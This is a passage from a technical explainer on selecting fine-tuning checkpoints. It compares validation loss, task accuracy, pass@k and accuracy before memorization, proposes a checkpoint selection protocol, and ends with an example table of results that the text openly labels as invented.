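| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Highest accuracy on validation questions | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.15 | +0.12 |

The agreement rule, which needs no answer key, finds the most common answer to each question across the run and keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. Choosing by loss was clearly worse than keeping the last checkpoint, while the small gains from the other two rules could be due to chance. The accuracy rule improved by 0.32 points in mathematics when the number of validation questions rose from 32 to about 300, and by 0.87 points in common sense when it rose from 32 to 1,024.

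The last checkpoint is therefore a reasonable default if the developer has chosen a sensible run length. These tests measured only correctness on familiar kinds of question, so a later checkpoint could still be worse in tone or on unfamiliar topics.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a wider gap between loss and success for agents, models that work through a task in several steps. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that completed the most development tasks always came from epoch 3 or later.

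Validation loss can also fall while a model gets worse at its task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to predict what a particular person would write in an online discussion and which side they would take. Average validation loss per token fell from 4.35 to 2.51 after one epoch, then rose to 2.67 by epoch 3. The tuned models named the right stance 19.5% of the time, down from 27.8% before tuning, even though the team chose the checkpoints that predicted stances best on validation data. Some of the errors were unusable answers. Each training response also contained a whole comment but only one stance label, so the model could lower its loss a lot by imitating how people write, without getting better at predicting their views.

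Validation loss is more useful for comparing similar runs. O'Neill and colleagues found that, with the same model, dataset and recipe, runs with lower validation loss tended to score better with a task-specific judge. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, but the relationship didn't carry over from one model family to another. Their main sweep trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples, too short for repetition to raise the loss much. Loss might therefore help a developer choose a learning rate in a short run but still be a poor way to choose among later epochs.

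### The case for validation loss

The best argument for watching validation loss comes from models that go on to reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tuned models on mathematics solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs, and then put them through reinforcement learning. They compared three measurements taken after SFT by how well each predicted the final ranking of the models:

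| Measurement after SFT | Rank correlation, Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation, Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The Mistral model's accuracy after SFT improved for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. The team also reports that eight epochs gave better results than two after SFT but visibly worse results after reinforcement learning.

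Success within 64 attempts, or pass@64, is the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers right, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a single-attempt accuracy of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%. Pass@64 matters because the kind of reinforcement learning they used makes progress on a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. Repeated SFT can make a model better at its usual approach but lose the alternatives, as happened when Ruan and colleagues trained for ten epochs. The model's single-attempt score would then rise even as it became a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

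In most of the experiments by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, two epochs on half the examples worked better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so the evidence doesn't favour stopping after one epoch. They suggest ruling out any model that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another. Loss can't rank models tuned on different datasets, because it partly depends on how closely each dataset resembles the validation text. The correlations come from only 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models, all tuned for mathematics.

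Other results conflict on whether very long SFT harms later reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026), a paper on mathematics for wireless signals, reports that the final SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse start for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. It attributes this to answers that had become too concentrated on the formats in the training set. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), doubling SFT from 2,000 to 4,000 updates lowered training loss from about 0.16 to 0.0004, close to full memorization, but made little difference to the model after reinforcement learning.

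A developer who stops after SFT has less reason to rely on these results. Even so, a steep rise in validation loss is a reason to check for overconfidence and lack of variety.

### Accuracy before memorization

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, use the training examples themselves to predict how well a model will do on new ones. They measure whether the model could solve a training problem in its own way before it learned to recite the reference solution:

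1. After each epoch, the model writes several solutions to every training problem, and a program records the share with the right final answer.
2. The researchers compute the perplexity of the reference solution. Once it drops to a threshold $p$ or below, they count the problem as memorized.
3. They keep the highest accuracy the model reached before memorization, or its current accuracy if that is lower.
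4. They average the results over the training set.

For problem $i$ at epoch $m$, the score is

$$a_i(m) = \min\Big\{\max_{m' \le m}\big(\text{Acc}_i(m') \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{Perp}_i(m') > p]\big),\ \text{Acc}_i(m)\Big\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model solves one problem in 70% of attempts before memorizing it and another in only 10%. By the last epoch it gets both right every time. Its training accuracy is then 100%, but its average accuracy before memorization is 40%, and that is roughly the accuracy to expect on new problems.

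Accuracy before memorization predicted test accuracy well for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and MATH, explaining 88 to 97% of the variation across runs and checkpoints. Most runs trained for one to six epochs on the full training sets of about 7,500 problems, but some trained for 12 epochs on a quarter of the problems, which is close to heavy small-data tuning.

Scores on individual problems also help detect templates. The researchers took models trained for six epochs and started the answer to a training problem with "First" or "We know that", words that differed from the memorized solution. Accuracy fell much more on problems the model had rarely solved before memorizing them. The model was mostly reproducing memorized text on those problems, but it could still reach the answer by a different route on others. The same model can therefore have a template for one example and a more general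 skill for another.

This measure has limits as a way to choose a checkpoint. The developer has to set the threshold $p$ using one to three runs whose test accuracy is already known. Once a model has memorized every example, its score can't rise, and it falls only if the model starts getting training problems wrong. The measure would therefore miss most damage that later epochs do to calibration or to answers on other subjects. It also requires answers that a program can grade. For the houseplant model, a developer could instead check how often replies to training prompts were polite before the model could recite the reference answers, but this version is untested.

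### A selection protocol

These findings suggest a procedure for choosing a checkpoint after heavy tuning:

1. Before training, set aside validation examples for measuring loss, several hundred selection prompts, a set of prompts on unrelated topics and in other formats, and a final test set. People who wrote none of the training data should write the unrelated prompts and the final test.
2. Save a checkpoint after every epoch. Treat the last one as the default, and include the untuned model with a careful prompt as a comparison.
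3. Measure task success on the selection prompts, using a program or a factual checklist where possible. Drop checkpoints that are worse by clearly more than the sampling error.
4. Test the remaining checkpoints on the unrelated prompts, including questions with a "not sure" option. Drop any that do clearly worse than another or that use stock phrases out of place.
5. Measure calibration on familiar and unrelated questions, before and after temperature scaling. If two checkpoints are otherwise about equal, keep the one with the lower validation loss.
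6. Ask readers to compare the finalists without knowing which model wrote what. Show several answers to each prompt, so that a lack of variety is visible, and record their lengths.
7. Run the final test once, on the chosen checkpoint, the last checkpoint and the untuned model.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but nobody has tested the whole. Chang and colleagues showed that selecting by task success works better than selecting by loss, though not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. Ruan and colleagues compared selection rules and found that their most accurate LoRA checkpoint on familiar tasks did worse on others, which supports testing on unfamiliar tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues suggested stopping once the model predicts every training token. This could save some epochs, but that point came too late for one of their three models. The evidence for using loss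 to separate otherwise similar models comes mainly from cases where reinforcement learning follows. Calibration should be a check and not the main target, because Mukhoti and colleagues found that the best-calibrated checkpoint made more mistakes. Nobody has shown that step 4 reliably picks out a model with a broad disposition after tuning on a few hundred examples.

With invented results for the houseplant model, the choice might look like this:

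| Checkpoint | Passes a checklist on 400 plant questions | Suitable answers to 400 unrelated prompts | Calibration error (points) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3 | 74% | 71% | 8 | 1.4 |
| Epoch 10 | 85% | 70% | 13 | 2.1 |
| Epoch 30 | 87% | 58% | 27 | 3.6 |

Choosing by validation loss would give epoch 3, and choosing by the plant questions alone would give epoch 30. Epoch 10 is the better choice. It scores two points lower than epoch 30 on plant questions, but that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points. It scores 12 points higher on unrelated prompts, a gap more than three times its standard error. If epoch 10 does no better on the final test than the untuned model with a careful prompt, the developer can use the prompt instead.
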